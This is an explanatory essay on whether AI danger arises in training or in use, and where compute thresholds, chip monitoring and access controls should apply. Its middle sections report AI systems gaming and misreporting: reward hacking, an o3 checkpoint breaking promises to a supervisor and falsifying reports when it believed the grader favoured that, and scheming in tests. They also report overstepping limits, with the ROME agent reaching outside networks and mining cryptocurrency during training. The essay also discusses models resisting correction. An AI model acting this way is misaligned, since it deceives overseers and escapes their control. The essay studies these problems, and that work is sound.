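# Whether AI Danger Arises in Training or in Use, and Where Nonproliferation Controls Should Apply

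## The stages of a model's life and the question of where danger arises

Artificial intelligence (AI) models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude are created by one very large computation, called training, and then used through many smaller ones, called inference. Some governments and researchers fear that a sufficiently capable model could help someone build a biological weapon, or could act against its developers' intentions in ways that nobody can undo. Some proposals for keeping such models from spreading would control training, mainly by tracking the specialized chips and data centers it requires. Others would control use, by deciding who may run a model and monitoring what those people ask it to do.

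How much a government needs to control training or use depends on when in a model's life the danger arises. Rules on use would come too late to prevent a catastrophe that begins while the developer is still training the model. If a catastrophe can begin only after outsiders gain access, a government could in principle leave training unregulated. There is also a period between training and public release, sometimes lasting months, when only the developer has the working model.

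### From pre-training to released weights

A trained model is a very long list of numbers called weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which more than 100 independent experts wrote for policymakers, describes weights as the strengths of the connections between the nodes of a neural network, and training as the process that adjusts them when the network makes mistakes. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model on suitable hardware.

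In pre-training, the first stage, the developer feeds the network billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, from which it learns general patterns. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips and produces a "base model" that has broad knowledge but is not yet a polished assistant.

Researchers measure the computation (or "compute") used to train a model in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as a single multiplication of two numbers. The total for a training run depends on factors such as the number of weights, the amount of data and how many times the run goes over the data (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*). A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations per second would need about 3,200 years to complete 10²⁶ of them, and 20,000 such chips, all working at full speed, would need about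 two months. A training-compute threshold is a number of FLOP above which a law imposes duties on a training run or forbids it. A US threshold, in Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, required companies to notify the government of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ if the data were mainly biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. In one part of it, the model learns from more examples, chosen for a particular purpose. In another, called reinforcement learning, the model tries tasks, a person or a program scores the attempts, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behavior more likely. For regulatory purposes, training includes both pre-training and post-training. Sastry and colleagues wrote in 2024 that post-training typically needs much less computation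 than pre-training. By early 2026, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, gains in capability came increasingly from post-training and from extra computation during use.

Inference means running a model to produce outputs. Most people encounter it when a chatbot answers them, but it also happens during training, because a model has to run to attempt a task. A model in reinforcement learning may write code or operate software thousands of times before anyone has decided to deploy it. One inference uses far less computation than a training run, but there are so many that, according to Sastry and colleagues, inference already accounted for most of the world's AI computation in 2024.

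Developers usually alternate between post-training and testing until the results satisfy them, saving "snapshots" of the model along the way. They may also keep a "helpful-only" version without safeguards to find out what the model can do when it doesn't refuse requests.

Then the developer's own staff start to use the model. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) gives the usual definition of this internal deployment as making a system available only to the organization that developed it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) also distinguishes it from development, when a tool exists but is not yet operational. An internally deployed model already does useful work, often with fewer safeguards than customers would get and with permissions that no customer has, such as the ability to launch training runs.

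In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) object to the word "exclusively" in definitions of internal deployment. They would define internally deployed models by the privileged tasks they perform, such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining the developer's infrastructure, since a model that does these things may also be on public sale. The objection seems right, at least for the purpose of finding danger, because a model with write access to its developer's training code is no safer when the public can also use it. Internal deployment is better understood as the use of a working model inside its developer's organization than as a class of secret models.

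External deployment makes the model available to customers or the public. The developer often keeps the weights and lets outsiders send queries through a website or a programming interface. Customers then use a system that includes the model and other components. For example, GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that adds a chat window, web access and content processing. Because each query passes through the developer's system, the developer can log it, block it or close the account that sent it.

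The developer gives up that position if it publishes the weights for anyone to download, which makes the model open-weight. Nobody can recall the copies afterwards, and users can remove safeguards more easily and run the model unmonitored. Theft has much the same effect, though at first only the thief benefits and the developer may not know. Publication and theft are not really stages, since a developer may never publish and a thief can steal the weights at any time after the first snapshot exists.

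The American company Anthropic describes one model's recent passage through this sequence in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview (a system card is a developer's report on a model's abilities and risks). Early signs during training pointed to very strong capabilities, so Anthropic held a 24-hour review, its first of this kind, before it let staff use an early version widely. The review was meant to give some assurance that the model would not damage internal systems. Internal use began on February 24, 2026. Six weeks later, on April 7, Anthropic published the card and offered the model to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity work. It had decided against general release because of the model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. *AI Behind Closed Doors* reports a longer period for GPT-4, which OpenAI had available internally for six months before its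 release. Developers now report on this period separately. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published in November, has one section on data and training and another on internal deployment.

The stages of a model's life overlap in practice. Anthropic's staff received an early version in February, and the company has said that they used the model widely during the later stages of its development. OpenAI's researchers used Codex, its coding agent, to monitor and debug the training run for Codex releases. Developers also keep fine-tuning models after release. Kwon and Casper attribute much regulatory confusion to an assumption, borrowed from ordinary product law, that development ends before deployment begins. With AI, using one model internally is often a step in training the next. Charnock and colleagues mention that a misaligned model could poison its successor's training data, which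 would be part of both the older model's use and the newer one's training.

### Four things "danger arises in training" can mean

One meaning of the phrase is that the harmful property forms in training. That property might be misalignment, which is a model's pursuit of goals its developers did not intend, or knowledge of how to grow a pathogen. In this sense the phrase is very often true but settles little, because training sets the weights, and most of what a model knows or tends to do forms there, whether harmless or dangerous. There are exceptions. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026), a study of AI agents that operate computers, separates bias acquired before release from excessive authority, which enters only at release. For example, an agent with unremarkable behavior can become dangerous when someone gives it the credentials for a payment system.

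A much stronger claim is that the harm itself happens during training, to people or systems outside the run. For this to happen, the unfinished model needs some way to affect the world, through the tools it practices with, a flaw in its confinement or the people who read its outputs. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), by METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, says that a misaligned agent might try to sabotage research or copy out weights during internal use, and adds that such risks could occur even in training or fine-tuning. The paper presents this only as a possibility, and evidence that properties form in training does not by itself support it.

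The claim that danger arises in training may also mean that training is where the situation becomes irreversible. METR argues something similar in a footnote. If a developer withdraws a model from the public, public misuse stops, and if staff stop using it, the risks of internal use stop too. Stopping a training run leaves a risk in place, because the weights remain and somebody may steal them. METR therefore calls training "much less reversible." It is not completely irreversible, since a developer that holds every copy can still delete them all, though it has little wish to after spending hundreds of millions of dollars. The situation becomes irreversible when a copy leaves the developer's control. Training makes this possible, and strong security can delay it.

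Finally, the phrase can mean that danger is easiest to detect and stop in training, wherever the damage would eventually occur. Sastry and colleagues rely on this reading. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips in large, power-hungry data centers, whereas a single copy of the finished model runs on comparatively little hardware and is very hard to find. This is one reason they think rules on use are insufficient by themselves. They cite nuclear materials as a precedent. States control uranium sales and enrichment, even though a bomb would do its damage elsewhere, because enrichment is slow, conspicuous and necessary. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* also separates where a risk arises from where to control it. For each risk, it identifies where the risk first enters and then which controls can still act early enough to change the outcome.

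A hypothetical case shows how much answers to the question of where danger arises can differ. Suppose a developer uses reinforcement learning to teach a model to run a simulated business, and the scoring program rewards profit but doesn't detect when the model deceives its simulated suppliers to get it. The model develops an unintended goal of gathering resources, by deception if necessary. It passes its tests. Engineers use it to write code for four months, and it does no harm because the work gives it no opportunity to. Then a criminal group copies the weights. A year after training ended, the group is using the model to run frauds on rented chips when the model, trying to take over more machines for itself, brings down a hospital network.

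The harmful goal formed in post-training. The harm happened in use a year later, and was caused by people who had no dealings with the developer. The theft made the situation irreversible, because until then the developer could have deleted every copy. It is less clear where the danger was easiest to detect and stop, because that depends on what one was looking for. An inspector counting chips would have seen a large training run and might have had the power to halt it, but nothing visible from outside would have set it apart from a harmless run. Better tests before internal deployment might have exposed the goal. Better security in the fourth month would have prevented this particular harm even if no one had learned of the goal. The developer's monitoring of queries would have caught nothing after the theft, because the thieves sent the developer no queries.

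Most of the answers would change if the criminals had instead opened an account with the developer and asked for help with a fraud. This would be misuse, a person's deliberate use of a model to do harm. The model would still have learned the relevant skill in training, but the harm would have followed from external deployment, and the developer could have detected and refused the request.

So a person may believe that every catastrophe will happen in use and still favor controls on training, because training is the stage inspectors can see. Someone convinced that bad goals form in training may still put the main control just before internal deployment, when there is a working model to test. Anyone arguing about where to regulate has to specify which of the four meanings they rely on, because evidence for one is not evidence for another.

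### Controls on chips and controls on access

These controls share the purpose of nonproliferation, an arms control term for keeping a dangerous capability from spreading to more actors. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2022), a Washington think tank, describes nonproliferation regimes such as the nuclear treaty as attempts to prevent access to the technology underlying a weapon. It distinguishes them from limits on numbers, rules on use in war, and bans, which prohibit making or stockpiling a weapon but leave the technology accessible. The line between bans and nonproliferation is less clear for AI. A threshold that stopped everyone from training models above a certain size would resemble a ban. If a few existing developers were licensed to exceed it, it would look more like nonproliferation. Both would limit the spread of models above the threshold by keeping some from being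 trained.

One family of controls applies to chips and facilities. It centers on compute monitoring, which means tracking AI chips and what their owners use them for, including by inspecting data centers. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) lists many forms of it. Authorities could track shipments from the manufacturers, require chips that report their location, concentrate computation in a few registered data centers, or install shut-off switches there. They could also extend controls to the factories that make the chips and the machines those factories depend on.

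The other family of controls governs access and queries. Access controls determine who may use a model and with which features. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, describes a single model in two configurations. Fable 5.1 is open to general use and has extra safeguards in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards, and only vetted people and organizations get direct access to it. Query monitoring means examining requests to a model and its answers in order to detect or stop harmful use. When Anthropic launched the earlier Fable 5 in June, it had a less capable model answer queries on some sensitive topics. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Barnett and colleagues group controlled access with the physical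 and digital security of the weights. This makes sense because a developer can set terms of access only while outsiders have no copy of the weights.

Chip controls and access controls can each apply at more than one stage of a model's life. Data centers run inference as well as training, so chip controls can affect both. Barnett and colleagues treat the power to restrict training, post-training and inference as three separate capacities, each of which can draw on controls over hardware. They note that if dangerous models already exist, governance has to concentrate on inference, and measures specific to training become much less relevant. Access rules can also bind a developer's own employees months before any customer sees the model.

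## Dangers that arise while a model is being trained

Developers choose the tasks and scoring rules for training, but they don't write the model's goals. Training strengthens whatever tendency produces high scores, and different tendencies can produce the same behavior. In a well-known small-scale example, researchers rewarded a game-playing program for collecting a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level. The program learned to run to the right, which looked the same as seeking the coin as long as the coin stayed in its usual place.

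Here, a model has a "goal" if it behaves as if it were pursuing something, consistently enough that assuming so helps predict what it will do. A model can have a goal in this sense whether or not it has feelings or desires.

### How training spreads goals nobody chose

Suppose a model attempts a programming task ten times, and an automatic grading program passes five of the attempts. In three of the passing attempts and one of the failing ones, the model's written reasoning includes a guess about what the grader will check. Such guesses appear in 40% of all attempts but 60% of the successful ones. If training only made the model repeat its successes, the rate of guessing would rise from 40% to 60%, even though the grader never read the reasoning. Real training changes the model's weights much less at each step, but it takes a great many steps.

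Biologists describe this with the Price equation. In its simplest form, the change in a trait's average from one generation to the next equals the covariance between the trait and reproductive success, divided by average success. In the example, the covariance is 0.1 and the average success is 0.5, which gives the rise of 0.2. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the equation to reinforcement learning. In its simplest experiment, a small artificial learner chose among actions of varying quality, and only quality earned reward. Some actions also had a trait that did not affect the reward but tended to accompany high or low quality. The trait spread when it accompanied high quality and declined when it accompanied low quality, and the equation closely matched both changes. A trait that none of the actions displayed could not spread. Training of this kind can only strengthen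 a tendency that the model already shows at least occasionally.

The guessing in the example is a mild form of reward-seeking, which *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines as the degree to which a model represents its grader and lets its behavior depend on what it believes the grader rewards. The paper distinguishes this from reward hacking, which means getting a high score by a trick. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026) describes a coding agent that reward hacked during training by finding the reference solutions to its tasks in project histories or on the web instead of solving the tasks, until the developers closed off both sources. A model could learn such a trick as a narrow habit, without any general tendency to consider what its grader rewards. A reward-seeker might never cheat, because a good grader rewards honest work.

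A reward-seeker behaves like a model with the intended goal as long as the grader rewards what the developer wants. Their behavior diverges when the grader makes mistakes or there is no grader. The reward-seeker may then do what looks correct instead of what is correct, or stop following the developer's intentions altogether. Højmark and colleagues also allow that a model might seek approval as a means to another goal, such as avoiding modification. Such a model would have no reason to keep seeking approval from graders that could no longer affect that goal.

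A model can score well in training without representing reward at all, so it isn't obvious that training should produce reward-seekers. In the extreme case, the model could memorize a good action for every training situation. The blog post *Physics of RL* uses a simplified mathematical model to work out when reward-seeking would still dominate. In this setup, each attempt at a task either includes reasoning about reward or relies on task-specific skills. Both approaches improve with practice, and whichever scores better becomes more common. What is learned in one environment partly carries over to similar ones. Working out what the grader rewards is useful in almost every environment, while a trick for one kind of task helps little elsewhere, so adding environments favors reward-seeking. With enough variety, it can dominate even if it starts out very rare.

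This result depends on assumptions that the post calls unrealistic. Reward-seeking must give some advantage on average and carry over between environments at least as well as ordinary skills do. Each attempt must also be either wholly reward-seeking or not reward-seeking at all. A reader commented that arithmetic probably generalizes well too, though nobody would call it reward-seeking. Varied training should favor any widely useful habit, including many that developers want.

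In December 2026, Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behavior in AI models, published a more general framework in *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. The framework breaks down changes in how often a trait appears into the separate training pressures behind them, so that researchers can measure pressures they previously argued about in words. It predicts that, with computation held fixed, more varied training favors strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* places reward-seeking in a wider family of motivations that training may favor because they lead to high scores. It says these motivations are far from certain to emerge, since some training techniques can make the intended motivations score nearly as well.

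### Measuring reward-seeking in OpenAI's o3

A model's written reasoning sometimes mentions the grader. When researchers asked one version of OpenAI's o3 for a random odd number, a stray block of data nearby indicated that a grader would reward even numbers. The model reasoned that it should please the grader and answered 4. But written reasoning is an unreliable measure, because a model can act on a belief without writing it down, and what it writes often doesn't match what it does. Højmark and colleagues at Apollo and OpenAI instead changed what the model believed about its grader and recorded whether its behavior changed.

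They did this by fine-tuning copies of the model on invented documents, such as memos, news articles and training manuals, about 4,600 for each belief. One copy might learn that OpenAI's grader rewards double quotation marks in computer code while OpenAI's leadership prefers single ones. A second copy learned the reverse. Quotation marks make no difference to how such code runs, so neither choice is better. The measure of reward-seeking is the gap between the two copies:

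gap = (rate of double quotes when the grader favors them and leadership does not) − (rate of double quotes when leadership favors them and the grader does not)

The documents give the grader and another authority conflicting preferences because a belief about the grader's preferences alone proved ambiguous. In early trials, models inferred that if one authority liked a style, the others probably did too, so a model might adopt the grader's style to please its users rather than to seek reward. The researchers didn't just state the preferences in the prompt because a capable model might disbelieve them or recognize a test.

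The team applied the method to four checkpoints, or saved versions, from a reinforcement learning run that trained o3 for capability and included no safety training. They made 36 fine-tuned copies of each checkpoint, covering three features of coding style and every pairing of the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. They compared the copies on 14 coding evaluations. On average, the model sided with the grader more strongly at later checkpoints, whichever authority opposed it. When the conflict was between two other authorities, the gap changed comparatively little. Later checkpoints were therefore more sensitive to the grader in particular, not to authorities in general. Of the four evaluations the team examined most closely, two showed the rise clearly and two gave mixed results.

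Because quotation marks are harmless, the researchers repeated the experiment with honesty. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other copy learned the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, even though it could not finish its task without it.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards task completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
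|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The change of belief roughly doubled the odds of promise-breaking at the early checkpoint and multiplied them by nearly 70 at the late one. Before the researchers changed its beliefs, the late checkpoint was already breaking the promise at close to the 87% rate. Believing that the grader wanted task completion left that rate roughly unchanged, and believing that the grader wanted honesty made the model mostly honest. A tester who saw only the honest copy might have concluded that the model kept its promises. A second test, in which the model had a reason to falsify regulatory reports, showed the same pattern.

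The researchers checked their method on models whose leanings they already knew. They trained three copies of an open-weight OpenAI model, one each to please the grader, users and leadership, and the method mostly identified whom each copy had been trained to please. The exception was the user-pleasing copy, which still leaned slightly toward the grader on three of four evaluations. The researchers attributed this to weak training. They also tested models that Redwood Research had trained to reward-hack. That training raised the average gap in the grader's favor from 33 to 86 percentage points in the OpenAI model, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5, another open model.

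All this is good evidence that reinforcement learning made one model more of a reward-seeker on coding tasks, before any safety training. It is less clear how general the effect is. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) looked for the same effect in Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after this kind of reinforcement learning, and didn't find it. Olmo's training may have been too short or too uniform to produce the effect, as the theories above would predict, or something peculiar to o3's training may have caused it. We can't tell which from one failed replication on a different model.

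Anthropic has found related signs in its own models. According to the paper on o3, a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it. In Claude Fable 5, internal representations differed between environments that were easier and harder to exploit, and the difference grew over training. When Anthropic suppressed the representation of the grader, the model's behavior changed and its training reward fell. These results concern awareness of graders, which a model can have without putting the grader's wishes first.

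### Harm during the training run

The dangers described so far are tendencies inside the model that would do damage only later. A training run can also do damage directly, because an agent in reinforcement learning already runs programs and uses networks, usually in sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments meant to contain its actions. According to *Let It Flow* (2025), a technical report from a team linked to the Chinese company Alibaba, generating practice attempts typically takes up roughly 70% of reinforcement learning time, so the unfinished model is in use for most of such a run. The team's software can run tens of thousands of sandboxes at once.

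The same report contains the clearest published account of unauthorized action during training. While the team was training ROME, an agent for programming and similar work, Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged security violations from the training servers, including attempts to reach internal network resources and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected an outside attacker or a badly configured network. But the violations recurred at irregular intervals over several runs, and the team compared the alert times with its training records and found that the alerts coincided with episodes in which the agent was running code. The team found from the logs that the agent had started the relevant actions itself. In one episode it opened a remote-access connection to a machine outside the company's cloud. In others it used the training chips to mine cryptocurrency.

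None of these actions was requested in a task or needed to complete one. The team describes them as "instrumental side effects" of reinforcement learning, but if mining didn't help with the task, it is unclear what it was instrumental to. The agent may instead have been reproducing something from its earlier training data that reinforcement learning had not removed. The cause matters less here than the fact that the actions reached real systems during training. In the previous section's terms, the training process involved actual harm, not just the formation of a harmful property.

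The harm was small. The mining diverted chips and raised costs, and the team worried about its legal exposure. After a firewall alert, the team built training examples in which the agent takes the safe course when a task contains a security trap. Tighter network limits on each sandbox, which the team's software supports, would also help, whatever the size of the training run. But developers want agents to practice in realistic conditions, which often include live networks. The coding agent that took solutions from the web could do so only because its training environment gave it web access. The incidents that several companies disclosed in 2026 happened later, during tests or internal use, but also involved models reaching systems they were not supposed to access.

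Tests run after training come too late to prevent such actions. Anthropic's 24-hour review of Claude Mythos Preview, for example, could not have prevented anything the model had already done in a training environment. Developers would also have to test the model during training, preferably before giving it new tools or wider network access.

### The case for stopping large runs

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit, wants governments to halt the largest training runs, and its draft international agreement would do this by limiting computation. Its argument starts from the problem that the coin illustrates. Training rewards a model for behaving well, whatever goals produce the behavior, and MIRI expects those goals to differ from the ones developers intended. This is tolerable while models are weak, because people can notice bad behavior and retrain the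 model. A model much more capable than people might stop them from correcting it. Developers could not then learn from the failure and try again, which is how engineers usually make new technology safe. Because nobody can reliably predict which run will produce such a model, or yet read a model's goals from its weights, MIRI concludes that the safe course is not to start the largest runs.

The work on o3 supports the first part of this argument. A leading developer's training run strengthened a tendency that the developer had not asked for and that was hard to see in ordinary behavior. The later steps of the argument are forecasts about models more capable than any in these experiments. An o3 checkpoint that breaks a promise to finish some code is very different from a model that could prevent its own correction, and the experiments don't show that one leads to the other.

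Even if misalignment does form in training, the amount of computation is only a rough guide to how much misalignment forms. If van der Weij and colleagues are right, two runs with the same number of FLOP can differ greatly in how strongly they favor reward-seeking, depending on how varied their tasks are. A training-compute threshold would not distinguish between them. MIRI could fairly answer that the threshold is meant to limit capability, because a misaligned model is only as dangerous as it is capable, and computation predicts capability better than it predicts goals. But the case for a threshold would then rest mainly on forecasts of what capable models could do, and much less on the experimental evidence about goals.

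One reply to MIRI is that a bad disposition harms nobody until the model acts on it, so developers could train a model, test it thoroughly, and delete or retrain it if it failed. This would sacrifice far less than giving up the models that would have passed. The reply assumes that developers can contain the model while it practices, that they can keep others from copying the weights before testing ends, and that the tests would reveal a bad disposition. ROME shows that containment can fail in small ways with a modest model.

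### How far developers can trust the tests

A model may behave differently if it recognizes that it is being tested for misalignment. OpenAI uses "metagaming" to mean a model's reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the scenario it has been given. A model can reason about what an overseer would reward without having decided whether it is in training, in a test or in real use, so checking only whether it knows it is being tested would miss some cases of metagaming.

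In the work on o3, Højmark and colleagues examined two checkpoints on tasks designed to bring out reward-seeking. The models wrote about their graders in 30% to 32% of transcripts but took final actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%, so checking only the written reasoning would have missed some of the misbehavior. Models can also recognize tests for reward-seeking itself. In one selected transcript, a model favored the user over the grader and explained that graders would reward this choice. GPT-5.5, a later model, likewise treated a conflict between user and grader as a test and wrote its code the way the user wanted. These examples show that a model can score well on a test for reward-seeking because it is seeking reward, but they don't show how often this happens.

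Retraining a model that fails a test may make the next result harder to interpret. Training against misbehavior might change the model's underlying tendency, or it might only teach the model what graders reward in that setting. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a research summary, warns that the two outcomes can look identical while a grader is watching. It cites some preliminary support from earlier work, in which alignment training carried over to new situations significantly less well when the model was more aware of its graders.

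Developers also increasingly use other models to do the testing. An automated auditor puts a new model through many conversational scenarios and looks for worrying behavior. *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning* (Rosu and Wang, 2026) reports that these scenarios are often unrealistic, and that current auditing systems largely failed against models that researchers had deliberately made hard to audit. When Rosu and Wang first trained auditors by reinforcement learning, the auditors learned to manufacture alarming findings, a form of reward hacking in the tool meant to find misalignment. Scoring pairs of investigations against each other worked better, and a small model trained this way matched a much larger one. The small model's realism score rose from 4.6 to 14.0, slightly above the larger model's 13.1, but remained far below its audit quality score of 72.7. Low realism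 matters because unrealistic scenarios are presumably easier for a model to recognize as tests.

Many researchers nevertheless think that current training produces mostly cooperative models. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, first written for colleagues at Anthropic, evhub (2025) judges most current models to be "pretty well aligned" but remains very worried about future ones. Training can also spread good traits. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to reward honesty, openness to correction and concern for human welfare in realistic conversations on subjects such as health and law, and found evidence that the improvement extended beyond the situations in the training data. The Price equation would lead one to expect this, since nothing in it favors bad traits over good ones. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports that several leading models showed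 signs of scheming, or pretending to be aligned while pursuing another agenda, in controlled tests, but it also describes an early method for reducing this behavior.

Yudkowsky (2026), in *The Talker Does Not Control The Doer (in Current AIs)*, doubts that a cooperative manner is much evidence. Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, observed that the part of a current model that talks to people, apologizes and seems eager to obey did not seem to be in charge of the part that writes code. He compares the talking part to a friendly ambassador whose government is planning a war without telling the embassy. This is a conjecture about how the models work, based on personal observation, but it gives a reason to judge a model more by what it does during long tasks than by what it says in an interview. OpenAI's conversations about health and law would not meet this standard by themselves. The promise-breaking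 test comes closer, because the model has to use the forbidden tool or leave the work unfinished.

*Giving AIs safe motivations* (Carlsmith, 2025) calls an input dangerous if it gives the model a real chance of going rogue successfully, and safe if it doesn't. Developers can test behavior on safe inputs as often as they like. But they can't responsibly give a model a real opportunity to cause a catastrophe to see whether it takes it, and a capable model may recognize a fake one. Good behavior therefore has to carry over from safe inputs to dangerous ones the first time, and passing any number of tests doesn't prove that it will. evhub's two judgments are compatible for much the same reason. A model that rarely gets a dangerous input can be aligned well enough for its present work, but that is little evidence about a successor that gets them often.

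How much testing can replace limits on training therefore depends on what the model could do. If it could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried, its disposition matters much less, and containment during training followed by tests before use seems a reasonable answer to MIRI's argument. Ability is easier to measure than intentions, though a model that performed below its ability would make that measurement unreliable too. If a model could cause a catastrophe, developers would be relying on tests of disposition that already give ambiguous results with weaker models. MIRI's argument is strongest for such models, provided governments can tell in advance which training runs might produce them.

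Højmark and colleagues recommend auditing checkpoints for reward-seeking during training, not only after deployment. Comparing an early checkpoint with a late one can show reward-seeking increasing even when the final model looks well behaved. The method changes a model's beliefs by fine-tuning, which gives the model fewer signs that it is being tested than a staged conversation does. It requires the weights of several checkpoints, which developers seldom share with outsiders, and enough computation to fine-tune dozens of copies of each.

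## Monitoring chips and data centers to limit training

A government that wants to stop the largest training runs, as MIRI proposes, has to know where AI chips are and what their owners use them for. It also needs a rule about which runs to forbid, inspectors who can tell when someone breaks it, and a way to stop violators. This is practical only because the largest runs need so many chips.

### How much computation training takes

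Researchers commonly estimate the computation needed to train a language model like this:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, nearly all of them weights. Tokens are the words and pieces of words that make up the training text. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how each parameter should change takes about four more, or about six in total. The estimate suits pre-training best, because in reinforcement learning the model also has to generate its own attempts.

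A model with 70 billion parameters trained on 2.4 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (2.4 × 10¹²), or roughly 10²⁴ FLOP. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip that policy proposals often use as a unit of measurement, performs about 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second during training, around half its theoretical maximum. Sixteen H100s would need about four years for this run, but could complete a run of 10²² FLOP in two weeks. Finishing in a month would take about 770 chips for the 10²⁴ FLOP run and about 77,000 for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP.

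Using the finished model takes much less compute than training it. Each token takes about 2 × parameters FLOP, or 1.4 × 10¹¹ in this case, so the same sixteen chips could produce at most about 57,000 tokens a second. At ten tokens a second per conversation, which is faster than most people read, that is enough for more than 5,000 simultaneous conversations with a model that would take four years to train on the same chips. Real systems are slower because moving data in and out of memory takes time.

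Training is easier to detect than use, even though use takes more computation in total, because a large training run has so far needed many chips working closely together, while people can spread use over many small sites.

### Finding and registering the chips

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives the text of MIRI's draft agreement with a commentary on each article. It defines artificial superintelligence as AI so far beyond human abilities that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Under the agreement, the United States and China would lead a coalition of states to prevent anyone from building superintelligence. Either country could veto the coalition's decisions, and a technical body would coordinate the monitoring.

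The draft covers any cluster of connected chips with more computing capacity or memory than 16 H100s. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so hobbyists would rarely own that many. Reaching 10²⁴ FLOP would take four years on sixteen H100s and longer on a smaller set. Scher and colleagues estimate two years for sixteen chips because they assume less precise arithmetic, which the H100 performs twice as fast.

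Each country would have 120 days to find its clusters and bring them into declared facilities. It would submit a register listing the chips' location, type, quantity and connections, with serial numbers where possible, and update it at least every 90 days. Owners would have to give 14 days' notice and get approval before moving chips, and a broken chip would count as working until inspectors certified that it had been destroyed. Governments would not have to take ownership. A large data center could stay where it is, but the owner of a small cluster might have to move it to a larger center and use it remotely, as cloud customers already do.

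New chips are easier to track than existing ones because few companies can make them. Nvidia designs most AI chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the advanced processors they contain, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing their circuits. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that China has its own growing supply chain, but they still think monitoring production is feasible. The draft would require any factory that inspectors could not monitor to stop making AI chips.

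Finding chips that people have already bought is harder, especially when the cluster is small. Scher and colleagues consider data centers with 100,000 H100s easy to find because of their buildings and power consumption, and think intelligence services could probably find those with 10,000. They are unsure about clusters of 1,000, and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. For small sites, governments would have to rely on sales records, mandatory reporting, whistleblowers and police investigations.

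A month-long training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would use 77,000 chips, which is well within the range that intelligence services could detect. Scher and colleagues are unsure whether they could detect a month-long run of 10²⁴ FLOP, which would use about 770. With a stricter limit on training, a government can rely less on satellites and electricity meters and depends more on ordinary people and companies to report what they own.

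### Where to set the threshold

The draft would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. The limit for further training of existing models would be lower, at 10²³ FLOP. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, many of them open-weight. Nobody could stop people from using those models, but a government could still prevent large modifications to them. The technical body could exempt activities it considers safe, such as training systems for self-driving cars or medicine.

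Scher and colleagues say they would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before training, so they limit computation instead. They describe their limits as guesses and chose them conservatively enough that the 10²⁴ FLOP limit would have ruled out DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model trained with about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP that was near the state of the art in August 2025.

Existing laws use higher thresholds and mostly require developers to assess and report risks, not to stop training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), by the computer engineer Ansari, describes how the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high impact capabilities". Its developer must assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP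 and counts later fine-tuning toward the total. Developers of models above that threshold must publish information about a new model when they release it and report critical safety incidents. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework.

The revoked US order had a threshold for models and a separate one for data centers, which covered clusters with very fast connections and a capacity above 10²⁰ operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, a later bill would require developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to hand over code, training data and weights on request.

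In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would go further, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It has not become law. Citing the sponsors' summary, Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that the bill would pause work on systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations.

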